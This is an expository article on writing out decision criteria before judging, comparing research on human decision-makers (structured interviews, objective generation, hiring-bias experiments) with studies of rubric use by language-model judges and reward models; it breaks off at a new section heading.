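# Writing out decision criteria before judging, in people and in language models

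## Holistic and explicit judgment

A holistic judgment is a verdict based on an overall impression, with no fixed rule for combining the evidence. For example, a manager might talk to an applicant for an hour and come away convinced, or a teacher might read an essay and give it a B. In explicit judgment, the judge writes down what matters, checks the thing being judged against each point, and works out the verdict from the results. Psychologists have compared the two methods since the 1950s, when Paul Meehl tested clinicians' predictions about patients against simple formulas. AI developers now face the same choice when they write prompts asking language models to grade the work of other language models.

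In its full form, explicit judgment has five steps:

1. List the criteria. A criterion is a quality that the judge looks for in the thing judged.
2. Fix the list before seeing the candidates.
3. Cover every item on the list, including the dull ones.
4. Rate the items separately, so that the mark on one does not colour the mark on the next.
5. Combine the ratings by a rule chosen beforehand, such as a weighted sum or a requirement that every item pass.

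A rubric is a written set of criteria for grading something, with or without levels and weights. A rubric whose items are all answered yes or no is a checklist.

Many respected procedures leave out a step. In 1956, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman developed an early structured interview for the Israeli Army, whose interviewers had been giving each recruit one overall rating that predicted little about later performance. Kahneman had them score six traits separately, including punctuality and sense of duty, and a simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the earlier intuitive ratings had. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the average predicted best. In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019) apply this approach to company boards. They recommend defining the criteria in advance,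 scoring them independently, and withholding the overall verdict until the scores are in. But they advise against fixed weights, partly because executives reject them and partly because criteria can interact. Their method keeps the first four steps but leaves the last, reaching the overall verdict, to informed intuition.

### One assignment graded both ways

Suppose an instructor holistically grades two student reports on whether a town should repair its old bridge or replace it. Report A is twelve pages long, with handsome charts and a confident summary. Report B is half as long and clumsily written. The instructor reads both, then gives A an 8 out of 10 and B a 6. If a student asks why, the instructor explains that A was more thorough.

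To grade explicitly, she writes down four criteria and gives each a weight before opening either report, and decides not to change the list after that. Then she reads both reports for the first criterion only, marks them, covers the marks and goes on to the second.

| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question set | 0.3 | 7 | 8 |
| Gives evidence for its claims | 0.3 | 4 | 8 |
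| Counts all the costs | 0.2 | 3 | 7 |
| Reads clearly | 0.2 | 9 | 5 |
| Weighted sum | | 5.7 | 7.2 |

Report B now ranks above Report A, reversing the earlier order. A left out maintenance costs, which she missed on the first reading because nothing on the page pointed to the omission. The scores don't prove that B is the better report, because different weights can reverse the result. With a weight of 0.6 on clarity, 0.2 on answering the question and 0.1 on each of the others, A wins by 7.5 to 6.1. A would also get no credit for a brilliant idea about the bridge if the idea fit under none of the four headings.

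Researchers run much the same comparison with language models. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a model compares two versions of a section of a scientific paper, one written by a human and one by a model. One protocol asks which version is better and instructs the model to "judge holistically". In the other, a model first writes four to six weighted criteria for that section, and a separate model then scores each version from 0 to 10, one criterion at a time. The holistic prompt also names clarity, precision, fit and substance in brackets, so the two protocols are less distinct than they look.

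### Judge models and reward models

A judge model is a language model that grades or compares outputs, often those of other models. Developers use judge models because human graders are expensive at scale, and because older automatic measures, which count words shared with a reference answer, are poor at measuring the quality of open-ended writing. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of research on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a judge model explicitly checked it against human judgment.

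A reward model does similar work, usually as part of building or running another model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function that takes a question and an answer and typically returns a single number for quality. Developers use that number to pick the best of several answers, to filter machine-written training data, and to steer reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training shifts it toward those that score well. They can do without a reward model if a program can check the answer, as with a unit test for code, but usually not for advice or essays. Training can pass a reward model's errors on to the next model, so those errors can affect more than model rankings.

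One common way to train a reward model starts from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. If the model gives the better answer a score r⁺ and the worse one r⁻, training minimises −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as r⁺ rises relative to r⁻. The training data doesn't include the reason one answer was better. A discriminative reward model, which returns only the score, is therefore as opaque as an overall impression, though it applies one fixed function to every answer. Generative reward models write a critique before the score, which gives developers a place to put criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the systems whose makers report rubric-like criteria in their training or data pipelines, often with only partial documentation.

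### Bias and noise

Judgments go wrong in two ways. Bias is error in a consistent direction, and noise is scatter, either between judges who see the same case or between one judge's verdicts on different occasions. Jason Collins illustrates the difference with a bathroom scale: one that always reads four kilograms too heavy is biased, and one that gives a new reading each time you step on it is noisy. The two add up in a simple way:

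mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where noise is the standard deviation of the readings. If the scale that reads four kilograms heavy also scatters with a standard deviation of three, its mean squared error is 16 + 9 = 25, a typical miss of five kilograms. Removing the bias brings that down to three, and removing the scatter instead brings it down to four. Either repair helps, a point that Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* makes about criminal sentencing, where attention to bias has crowded out attention to scatter.

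Noise is easy to overlook because it can't be seen in a single verdict. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues describe a customer who accidentally sent the same application file to two offices of a financial firm, got two very different quotes and took the business elsewhere. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony report that when organisations test for noise, evaluations by supposedly interchangeable professionals often differ by 50% or more.

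Each of the five steps has its own purpose. Listing the criteria mainly guards against bias, such as the extra credit for leadership that an interviewer may give a tall man with a deep voice. If several judges share the list, it also reduces noise, because they look for the same things. Fixing the list early guards against a bias toward whoever made the first good impression. Otherwise, a judge who already leans toward one candidate can decide that this candidate's strengths are the ones that matter. Covering every item mainly guards against noise, because what a tired reader notices varies from day to day.

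Rating each criterion separately is meant to reduce the halo effect, in which one good impression spreads to unrelated qualities. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony give the example of investors who see an impressive product demonstration and then rate the management team too highly. The halo effect biases the verdict on that company. It also makes averaging the ratings less useful, because errors that share a cause don't cancel out as independent errors partly do. A fixed rule for combining the ratings removes one source of noise, since the same ratings always give the same verdict. It doesn't reduce noise in the ratings themselves, and a rule with bad weights biases every verdict in the same way.

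Judge models show both kinds of error. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models rate how positive or negative sentences were on a scale from 1 to 7, individual ratings differed from human ratings by 0.37 points on average, but the average bias was only 0.07 points because most of the errors cancelled out. Such ratings are suitable for comparing two large batches of text but less suitable for judging a single sentence.

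### Scoring the judges

Psychologists usually score a judge by validity, the correlation between the judgments and the outcome they should predict, such as an applicant's later job performance. A correlation of 1 means the judgments track the outcome perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship to it. An essay has no later outcome, so research on judge models mostly uses human raters' scores instead. These scores are an imperfect substitute because human raters disagree with each other.

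The intraclass correlation measures agreement between judges. It is the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from real differences between the things judged, rather than from differences between judges or from chance. Studies of language models often report Krippendorff's alpha instead, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for random scoring and negative for systematic disagreement. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's human raters reached an alpha of 0.86 when rating the sentiment of sentences, but only 0.68 when rating their toxicity.

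High agreement does not imply validity. Two teachers who both grade by page count will agree closely with each other. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, found something close to this in GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They had it score each answer five times, then removed the criteria and the reference answer and had it score again. The five scores stayed about as consistent, with alpha falling from 0.908 to 0.896, but they matched human scores less closely, with the correlation falling from 0.666 to 0.487.

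The third measure is accuracy on pairs. A judge sees two answers to a question, one of which human annotators have labelled as better, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks that one. The meaning of a score depends heavily on how the researchers chose the pairs. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 hard pairs, many chosen because the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini got 40.2% right and the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro got 57.3%. Random guessing gets 50% on average, and noise alone can't lower a judge's average accuracy below that, so a score of 40% is a sign of bias.

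### Reasoning first, or criteria first

Chain of thought is reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. A judge model that uses it may compare the two answers in any order and on any grounds before choosing one. Criteria-first prompting is narrower because the model must state what a good answer needs before it evaluates any. A prompt in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) applies this strictly. The model sees only the user's request, not the candidate answers, and must write four to seven questions about the response, each of which a judge can check independently. The judge must also use the criteria afterwards. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of judges that carry out several steps, excludes systems that generate a rubric but do not use it to organise the checking.

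It is easy to confuse the effect of writing criteria with the effect of extra reasoning in experiments, because a model that writes criteria first also writes more before it answers. In Zhang and colleagues' no-rubric condition, the model has to give a verdict without any intermediate reasoning. DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 38.8% to 57.8% when it wrote its own rubric first, but some of that gain may come from the reasoning rather than the criteria. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to vary one while holding the other constant.

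Yamauchi and colleagues did this with supplied criteria, meaning criteria that someone other than the judge had written. These are GPT-4o's correlations with human scores when it had no reference answer:

| | Verdict at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| No criteria | 0.422 | 0.487 |
| Supplied criteria | 0.641 | 0.638 |

Criteria helped far more than reasoning, and reasoning added nothing once the model had criteria. The second finding may not generalise. In *RubricEval* (2026), where judge models decide whether a response meets each criterion on a given list, reasoning before the verdict raised accuracy by 6.7 to 9.0 percentage points. Perhaps checking a single requirement takes more reasoning than giving a mark from 1 to 5.

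The results differ when the judge writes its own rubric. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model as a judge and measured its accuracy on pairs of answers at each stage. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts, during which such models learn to reason at length, raised accuracy from 85.8% to 89.5%. Telling the model to write a rubric or its own solution before judging brought it to 90.1%. Under the full prompt, the model writes weighted criteria for ordinary conversation, but for mathematics or code it solves the problem itself and compares the answers with its own solution. That seems sensible, since the criterion "is it correct?" doesn't help a judge that can't tell whether an answer is correct.

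Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, ran the cleanest test of self-written criteria. They gave two small judges, already trained to reason before choosing, rubrics that the underlying models had written. Average accuracy over four sets of pairs went from 55.0% to 52.8% for one judge and from 74.7% to 75.6% for the other. These small average changes combined the effects of rubrics that helped a good deal and rubrics that pushed the judge toward the wrong answer. A rubric from a larger model improved both judges. These results leave open when writing criteria down first improves a verdict, when it makes the verdict worse, and whether the judges who gain most are the weak ones, who overlook what matters, or the strong ones, who can write a decent list.

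## Whether judges can list the criteria that matter

Explicit judgment begins with a list of criteria, and later steps can't repair a bad list. An instructor who forgets maintenance costs can rate every other item perfectly and still favour the wrong bridge report. Decision researchers have measured how much people forget by asking them to list what matters to them in a decision of their own, then showing them criteria they might have missed. AI researchers have run a related test on judge models, comparing the models' rubrics with those written by human experts for the same request.

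### What people leave out

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, ran three studies with business students. They use "objectives" for the things a person wants from a decision, which become the criteria when that person compares the options. In the first study, students imagined they had not yet chosen a school for their MBA and listed everything that mattered to them in the choice. They then read a master list of 28 objectives, such as geographic location and the availability of electives, and ticked those that mattered to them. They then matched their own entries to the ticked items. A ticked item with no match was something the student cared about but had failed to list.

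The second study repeated this with executive MBA students, who ranked their ten most important items a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. In the third study, first-year students who were actually looking for a summer internship had a week to think about what they wanted from it, with a reminder partway through and encouragement to consult other people.

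| Decision | Participants | Relevant items | Listed unaided | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA programme | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 (56%) |
| Executive MBA programme | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 (54%) |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 (53%) |

Bond and colleagues say the share missed was "nearly half", but the averages come to slightly more than half in every study. Carelessness doesn't explain the omissions well. If some students had stopped early, those with the shortest lists should have ticked the most extra items, but in the first study list length and the number of extra items ticked had a slight positive correlation. The matching was also generous, with one student counting an enjoyable environment as a match for making good networking contacts.

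The internship students considered the items they had missed almost as important as the ones they had listed, rating them 6.8 out of 9 on average, against 7.4. They gave only 2.9 to an objective that the researchers had made up as a check, so they weren't simply rating every item highly. In the first study, 10% of students had failed to list the item they later ranked first, and in the second, 35% had.

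Still, people remember important criteria better than unimportant ones. If the students in the first study had forgotten items at random, they would have missed about 2.8 of their top five (5 × 7.6/13.6). They missed 1.4 on average, although they ranked the items straight after the matching and may have favoured the ones they had listed themselves.

Keeney had found similar gaps at Seagate Technology, a disc drive maker that had bought about a dozen software firms and needed common goals for them. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with topics such as customers and shareholders, and sent them their lists to correct. The combined list contained 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had named more than half. The executives agreed as a group that the combined list described what the company wanted, but they didn't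 each tick the items that mattered to them, as the students had. The 36% may therefore understate the share of their own objectives that they named.

Bond and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows that people with longer lists choose better. Forgetting a criterion changes the choice only if the options rank differently on that criterion than on the listed ones. A student who lists salary but forgets prestige may still pick the same employer if the best-paying firms are also the most prestigious.

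### Prompts that lengthen the list

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) looked at why people miss objectives, and at possible remedies, in a follow-up paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*. They asked students to list what they wanted from a poster for their room, showed them what they had missed, and asked why. Of the students, 49% gave answers that amounted to thinking too narrowly, such as fixing on a few things, and 36% said in effect that they hadn't thought hard enough.

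The researchers also sorted each master list from their earlier data into four groups of related items. In one study, students had listed an average of 2.60 items from their best group and 0.58 from their worst, compared with the 1.84 and 1.36 expected from an even spread across groups. That fits with narrow thinking, but some of the difference would appear by chance because the researchers identified each student's best and worst groups after counting.

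If people get stuck in one group of ideas, headings for the other groups should help. Twenty doctoral students listed what they wanted from a dissertation topic, then tried again under headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". On average, they listed 7.25 entries the first time and added 4.5 the second, and the additions covered 2.9 relevant items on the master list that they had missed at first. Some of this gain may have come from the second attempt itself rather than the headings.

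In the next experiment, with 158 MBA students, headings supplied at the outset raised the average number of entries from 9.2 to 12.7. But students with and without headings later ticked the same average number of items they had missed, 7.9, so the extra entries had not made the lists more complete. Students who saw four sample objectives did worse than those given no help, missing an average of 10.8 items. Memory researchers have found a similar effect, in which seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall.

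The third experiment compared ways to ask for a second attempt. After 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship, some reviewed their lists. The others first read a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives on the first attempt, that the missing ones matter just as much, and that most people can find more.

| Request after the first list | Average number added |
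|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Warning, then add any more under four headings | 3.56 |

Only a fifth of the students who got the plain request added anything, which suggests that most people think their list is finished until someone tells them otherwise. Adding headings to the warning made little difference, and that difference could be chance. Students rated the additions about as highly as their original entries (7.23 against 7.28). The comparisons between conditions count entries, though, and the experiment with headings shows that more entries need not mean better coverage. Bond and colleagues suggest trying to double the first list. For groups, they recommend that each member write a list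 alone before any discussion, since hearing other people's ideas can narrow a person's own.

### Rubrics written by judge models

The nearest equivalent for language models is RubricBench, the set of hard pairs that Zhang and colleagues drew from existing collections. They kept pairs in which the worse answer looks better, pairs whose requests have several requirements, including unstated ones (such as avoiding jargon when explaining blockchain to grandparents), and pairs in which the judgment depends on spotting faulty reasoning that a reader couldn't detect from the final answer alone.

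Two annotators then wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing either answer. A senior reviewer merged their drafts and kept the criteria they agreed on, usually four to six. Seven judge models chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with the human rubric. Each judge was 22.1 to 28.3 percentage points more accurate with the human rubric than with its own. With the human rubric, six of the seven judges got between 82% and 86% of the pairs right.

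Several judges scored below 50% without a rubric. Even a competent judge can score below chance because of how the pairs were selected. Suppose a judge picks the more polished answer half the time, regardless of content, and otherwise judges content with 80% accuracy. It will be right 90% of the time when the better answer is also the more polished one (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), but only 40% of the time when the worse answer is more polished (0.5 × 0.8). If the better answer is more polished in four pairs out of five, this judge scores 80% overall. If the benchmark includes only pairs where the worse answer is more polished, the same judge scores 40%. Real judges show a similar drop. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% on three general benchmarks without a rubric but scored 55.2% on RubricBench.

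The exact no-rubric scores are unstable, however. Zhang and colleagues report 40.2% for GPT-4o-mini, while *Support Vector Rubrics* reports 56.1% for a model of the same name on the same pairs, with a nearly identical prompt. It's also unclear whether the no-rubric judges in the original experiment answered without reasoning, since the printed prompt asks for a comparison and reasons first. The benefit of self-written rubrics is measured against these no-rubric scores. It looks substantial in the original results but vanishes in the later ones, where five judges averaged 57.4% accuracy without a rubric and 57.3% with a self-written one. The gap between self-written and human rubrics held up much better, at 24.1 points for GPT-OSS-120B in the later experiment.

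Zhang and colleagues compared five methods of generating rubrics with language models against rubrics written by people. The methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the criteria they generated matched no human criterion. CheckEval, which recovered the most, starts from broad criteria that people have chosen. The lists weren't too short, since three of the methods produced 13 or more items per request, but many of the items were irrelevant. Another model rated how necessary each criterion was to the request and put 17.9% of the model-written criteria in the lowest category, compared with 10.1% of the human ones.

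Having the models write more rubrics didn't improve their accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at about 57%. Repeatedly refining the rubrics barely changed either model's accuracy. With two items drawn at random from each human rubric, however, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4%, compared with 58.0% when it used a complete rubric of its own. With eight human items it reached 85.3%.

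A bad list of criteria can reverse a verdict. In one example, a user asked for generic Java code to convert SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, another kind of database, in "all the cases". No short program can do that, so the human-written rubric required an answer to admit this, define which queries it would support, and supply code for those. The model-written rubric required particular software libraries and design patterns, as well as coverage of all cases. One answer offered a partial converter but claimed it handled everything, while the other explained the problem and offered a limited version. The second answer won under the human rubric but lost under the model's because it failed on completeness.

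The model-written rubric for a request about savings failed in the same way. The user gave an amount and a period but no interest rate, and the rubric scored a response that calculated correctly with an invented rate above one that asked for the rate. In both cases the model had turned the wording of the request into a checklist without checking whether anyone could fulfil it. This problem is worst on requests that a model should refuse, because a checklist of the requested contents penalises refusal. Judges with self-written rubrics got 25% to 39% of the safety pairs right, while most judges scored above 90% with human rubrics.

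People also judge less accurately with a poor list of criteria than with a good one. On a sample of 100 pairs, two human evaluators reached 92% accuracy with human-written rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini's own accuracy fell from 83% to 54%. These results show that skilled judges can't make up for the wrong criteria when they have to stick to them. The human evaluators never judged without a rubric, so the experiment doesn't show whether Gemini's rubrics made them less accurate than they would have been unaided.

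### Correct rubrics, wrong verdicts

Even with human rubrics, the judges got about 15% of pairs wrong or more. Some of these pairs are open to reasonable disagreement. In others, Zhang and colleagues found that the judge had misapplied a sound rubric, and they describe four ways in which this happened:

- The judge treated a requirement as a preference. One rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that answer B had failed to provide it, then chose B for its better explanation.
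- The judge changed the weights. A request called for a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay format, both essential. The judge found that neither answer named a real NFL quarterback, then counted ticks and chose the answer that met four criteria out of five.
- The judge invented a tie-breaker. Both answers to a question about hydration met every criterion, and the judge chose one because it fitted "healthy hydration practices" slightly better, which was not on the list.
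- The judge was reluctant to reject an answer. In another version of the SQL case, one program didn't compile, and the other compiled but left the conversion itself as comments. The judge picked the second because it compiled, although it did almost nothing that the user had asked for.

The hydration case is partly a problem with the rubric. Both answers met all the listed criteria and the rubric had no rule for ties, so the judge had no way to choose. The other cases are failures to follow instructions, and a better list of criteria wouldn't prevent them.

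### How alike the two findings are

The students listed 44% to 46% of their relevant criteria, the Seagate executives named 36% of the company's, and the models recovered 26% to 54% of the experts'. These percentages measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable even though the ranges for people and models overlap.

The students were recalling their own aims, and each student decided which items on the master list were relevant. An omission was therefore a failure of memory or attention, which a reminder could fix. The models had to reproduce criteria that other people had chosen for a stranger's request. A model can fail at this because it overlooked something, misunderstood the user, or had a different and perhaps defensible idea of a good answer. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, but showing a model a master list and asking it to tick what matters could. If it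 ticked the human criteria it had left out, its omissions would resemble the students'.

The scoring was also stricter for the models than for the students. The students could match a vague entry to several specific items, which made their lists look more complete. Zhang and colleagues counted a match only if the generated criterion would accept and reject essentially the same answers as the human one, so "is the explanation detailed?" earned no credit for "does it mention concept X?" The models would have scored higher under the students' rules. A model did the matching for Zhang and colleagues, and it agreed with human checkers on 79% of a sample.

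Finally, Zhang and colleagues compared the models' rubrics with human rubrics that were each produced by two annotators and a reviewer. A single annotator might have recovered much less of the final list. They don't report how much the two drafts overlapped, which would be the natural baseline for a model. The Seagate case comes closer to this comparison because it compares individuals with a pooled list, and the individuals did poorly.

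The model experiment is stronger in one respect because it measured verdicts, whereas Bond and colleagues could only suppose that omissions lead to worse decisions. RubricBench shows that replacing only the list of criteria, for the same judge and answers, corrects about a quarter of the verdicts on hard pairs.

### Criteria written for each question

One remedy is to write new criteria for each question instead of reusing a general list. Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, had a model generate criteria suited to the user's question, such as depth or logical flow, and then score answers against them. They tested models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Compared with a standard judging prompt, the method raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 88.5% to 93.3% on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and from 63.2% to 64.6% on a set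 of conversations. GPT-4 didn't improve on the conversations. On a set of deliberately difficult chat pairs, GPT-4o-mini rose from 65.6% to 85.7%, while GPT-4 fell from 79.9% to 78.0%.

Gupta and colleagues also offer two theorems. The first is that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, some possible measure of quality can't be predicted by any weighted sum of those criteria. This is true but weak, because it doesn't show that the qualities people care about are of this kind. The second is that a scorer using only relevant criteria has a smaller error than one that also includes irrelevant ones. Gupta and colleagues assume that CARMO uses only relevant criteria, but whether a model can write such a list is the question at issue, and the RubricBench results suggest that it often can't. They also acknowledge that because the model samples its criteria, it may produce a different list each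 time, which brings back some of the noise that a shared list should remove.

### Criteria learned from past preferences

The other remedy is to work backwards from verdicts people have already given. If people preferred one answer to another, a model can look for what distinguished the two, and a criterion that explains many such choices is probably worth keeping. Auto-Rubric, the method in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025), does this with only 70 labelled pairs. For each pair, a model proposes criteria that should favour the preferred answer. A judge applies them, and if it picks the wrong answer, the model revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times.

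This produces a large pool with many near-duplicates. To thin it out, the method turns each criterion into a vector that represents its meaning and selects the set of n vectors with the highest value of

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

where the columns of E are the vectors, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a tolerance, which they set at 0.5. The determinant grows when the vectors point in different directions. For a single vector of length 1 it is 5. Adding a second one at right angles raises it to 9, while adding an exact copy leaves it at 5, so a duplicate earns nothing. The method stops when further criteria add too little, and it groups the 60 or so survivors under five headings.

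With these criteria, the small model Qwen3-8B rose from 74.4% to 80.9% on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark of preferences, while Claude 4 Sonnet rose only from 86.7% to 86.9%. Over four benchmarks, however, the two models gained about the same, 2.8 and 2.5 points. Some of the small model's gain came from having any good instructions, since a judging prompt written by people took it to 78.9%. Checking the criteria also helped, as the larger Qwen3-32B scored 79.8% with criteria it wrote in a single pass and 82.3% with criteria revised until they worked.

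Xie and colleagues stress that a rival reward model needed 26 million pairs to reach 78.2%. This comparison makes their method look a little better than it is, because the judge that reads the criteria had already learned a lot in its own training. The method also did poorly on harder material. When Zhang and colleagues ran Auto-Rubric on RubricBench with Gemini 3 Flash, it reached 56.8%, compared with 56.4% with no rubric, and 76% of its criteria did not match any human criterion.

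*Support Vector Rubrics* uses far more data, 36,591 labelled pairs, and concentrates on the difficult ones. It argues that self-written rubrics fail because they describe good answers in general, with criteria such as clarity that both candidates usually meet, when the judge needs criteria that tell two close candidates apart. The method builds a bank of about a thousand criteria and learns which of them to apply to a given request. It scores answer a against answer b as

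F = Σ αᵢ(x) · wᵢ · zᵢ

Here zᵢ is which answer the judge favours on criterion i and how clearly, wᵢ is the criterion's general importance, and αᵢ(x) is its relevance to the request x. Training minimises the usual reward-model loss, with F in place of the difference between two scores, so the method is in effect a reward model whose inputs are readable criteria. After each round, it finds the pairs it got wrong or only narrowly right, generates tempting but inferior answers to the same requests, and looks for new criteria that tell the answers apart. When judging, it uses six criteria, which it chooses by looking only at the request.

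With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, this method reached 82.8% accuracy on RubricBench, compared with 59.0% using self-written rubrics and 83.1% using human-written ones. The same bank also worked with four other judges without retraining, reaching 77% to 82%. In tests that removed one part of the method at a time, asking what makes a good response instead of what separates the two answers lowered accuracy by 9.3 points. Giving the six criteria equal weight lowered it by 18.5 points, to 64.3%. Using only the highest-weighted criterion still gave 81.5%, so most of the benefit on these pairs came from knowing which criterion was decisive.

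The result may not carry over elsewhere. The training pairs came from HelpSteer3, which is also one of the sources for RubricBench. The researchers removed overlapping text, but the annotators' shared tastes would remain. On the three general benchmarks, the judge averaged 87.2% with the learned criteria, 87.0% without a rubric, and 78.5% with self-written rubrics. The learned criteria also made the judge less accurate on the safety portions of two of those benchmarks. Only 33 criteria in the bank concern safety, because the training data contained few examples of good refusals.

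The learned and human rubrics reach the same accuracy but mostly make their errors on different pairs. They led to different results on 26.8% of the RubricBench pairs, with each correct on about half of those, and both failed on only 3.7%. A list can therefore miss many of the experts' criteria and still be as good as theirs, so the recall figures alone are a poor measure of quality. A list can also have gaps that a person would notice at once. When one user asked for a polished version of a self-introduction, the judge using the learned criteria preferred a bulleted list of suggestions to the rewritten text, because the bank had no criterion for whether the answer had done the task.

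## Fixing the criteria before seeing the candidates

A good list of criteria doesn't protect against a judge who can change it after meeting the candidates. Suppose a town is hiring a police chief. One applicant scores 9 for formal education and 4 for street experience, and the other scores 4 and 9. If education has weight w and street experience has weight 1 − w, the first applicant's lead is

[9w + 4(1 − w)] − [4w + 9(1 − w)] = 10w − 5

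The first applicant loses by half a point when w is 0.45 and wins by half a point when it is 0.55. Both weights are reasonable, so a judge who leans toward one applicant can pick the weight that favours that applicant and defend it honestly. With a longer list of criteria, some set of weights will still make either applicant the winner, as long as each is better on at least one criterion. A judge who fixes the weights beforehand can't choose them to suit her favourite, though she can still rate that applicant generously on each criterion.

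### The police chief experiments

In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tested whether people bend criteria in this way. Participants read about an applicant for police chief who was either a man or a woman, and either streetwise or formally educated. They rated how strong the applicant was on various qualities and, separately, how important each quality was for the job.

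Together, the two sets of ratings let the researchers separate two kinds of bias. If stereotypes change how people see the candidates, a streetwise man should seem tougher than a woman with the same record. If people instead adjust the criteria to favor the man, the two should seem equally tough, but people should give toughness more weight when the man has it. Uhlmann and Cohen found the second pattern. Participants gave the man and the woman credit for the same strengths, but treated only the man's particular strengths as the ones the job required.

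This bias is hard to spot in one person, because many people sincerely believe that a police chief needs a good education. Detecting it requires comparing groups who saw different applicants. The participants don't seem to have noticed it either, since those who shifted the criteria to favor the man considered themselves more objective than the others did.

In another experiment in the same paper, some participants committed to hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's gender. The discrimination disappeared in this group, which suggests that adjusting the criteria to suit the applicant had been causing it.

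*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports similar behaviour in six studies of hiring and college admissions. Participants let gender or race influence their choice, then justified it by inflating the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had. They favoured their own group in some studies and a different group in others, so people bend criteria to serve more than one kind of prejudice. Norton and colleagues argue that bending the criteria lets people appear unbiased even to themselves. If so, judges already believe they are being fair, and telling them to be fair won't help much.

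### A larger test of the hiring results

The police chief experiments had small samples. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, repeated parts of them with 3,251 American adults in *Creative destruction in science* (2020). They preregistered the study by publishing their planned analyses before collecting the data, which is also a way of fixing criteria early.

Each participant played the mayor of a town with soaring crime and a corrupt police department, and considered one applicant, named either Brian or Karen. The applicant was described as either streetwise or educated. The streetwise applicant had made many arrests and got along well with fellow officers, while the educated one had a law degree and spoke well in public. Participants rated the applicant's qualities, then how important each quality was, and then whether the town should hire the applicant.

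The researchers also asked 194 scientists to predict the results. The table shows the preference for Brian over Karen in standard deviations, so a negative number means a preference for Karen. The p-value is the chance of finding a difference at least this large if there were no real preference. The last column leaves out participants who failed attention checks or met other exclusion rules set in advance.

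| Evaluators | Predicted | Found | p, everyone | p, after exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.357 | −0.128 | 0.052 | 0.096 |
| Women | 0.110 | 0.018 | 0.661 | 0.047 |

Of the 194 scientists, 184 expected the men to discriminate against Karen, but the men rated her slightly higher than Brian. Tierney and colleagues describe this as favouritism toward women, but the evidence is thin. With about 920 male evaluators, the result is compatible with anything from no preference to one about twice as large as the one found. The evidence that the women preferred Brian is no stronger, and it reached the usual threshold of 0.05 only after the exclusions. The study does show that the original discrimination by men did not reappear.

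It doesn't show why. Attitudes may have changed in the 15 years since the first experiments, or participants may have guessed the purpose of the study and tried not to look sexist. Participants who had done a similar study before tended to favour Karen, which fits the second explanation. Real hiring committees might behave differently from people filling in an online survey.

The shifting of criteria also failed to replicate. Overall, the applicant's gender had no effect on which qualities participants considered important. The one exception appeared in a planned measure that correlated, for each participant, the applicant's perceived strength on each quality with the importance the participant gave it. A high correlation means that the participant gave more importance to the qualities they saw as the applicant's strengths. Participants who considered themselves highly objective adopted criteria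 that favoured Karen, the reverse of the 2005 result. People may therefore still bend criteria, but in a different direction. The evidence for this is weak because it concerns only some of the participants, and they rated their own objectivity after they had judged the applicant.

Tierney and colleagues did not retest the remedy. They combined the first experiment from 2005 with one from 2007 on feelings of objectivity, and every participant rated the importance of the qualities after reading about the applicant, so nobody committed to criteria first. Even if some had, the comparison would have revealed little, because the criteria showed no overall bias that commitment could have removed. The large study therefore neither confirms nor refutes the claim that early commitment prevents discrimination in hiring, which still depends on a small experiment whose companion results did not replicate.

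### Judging a study before knowing its results

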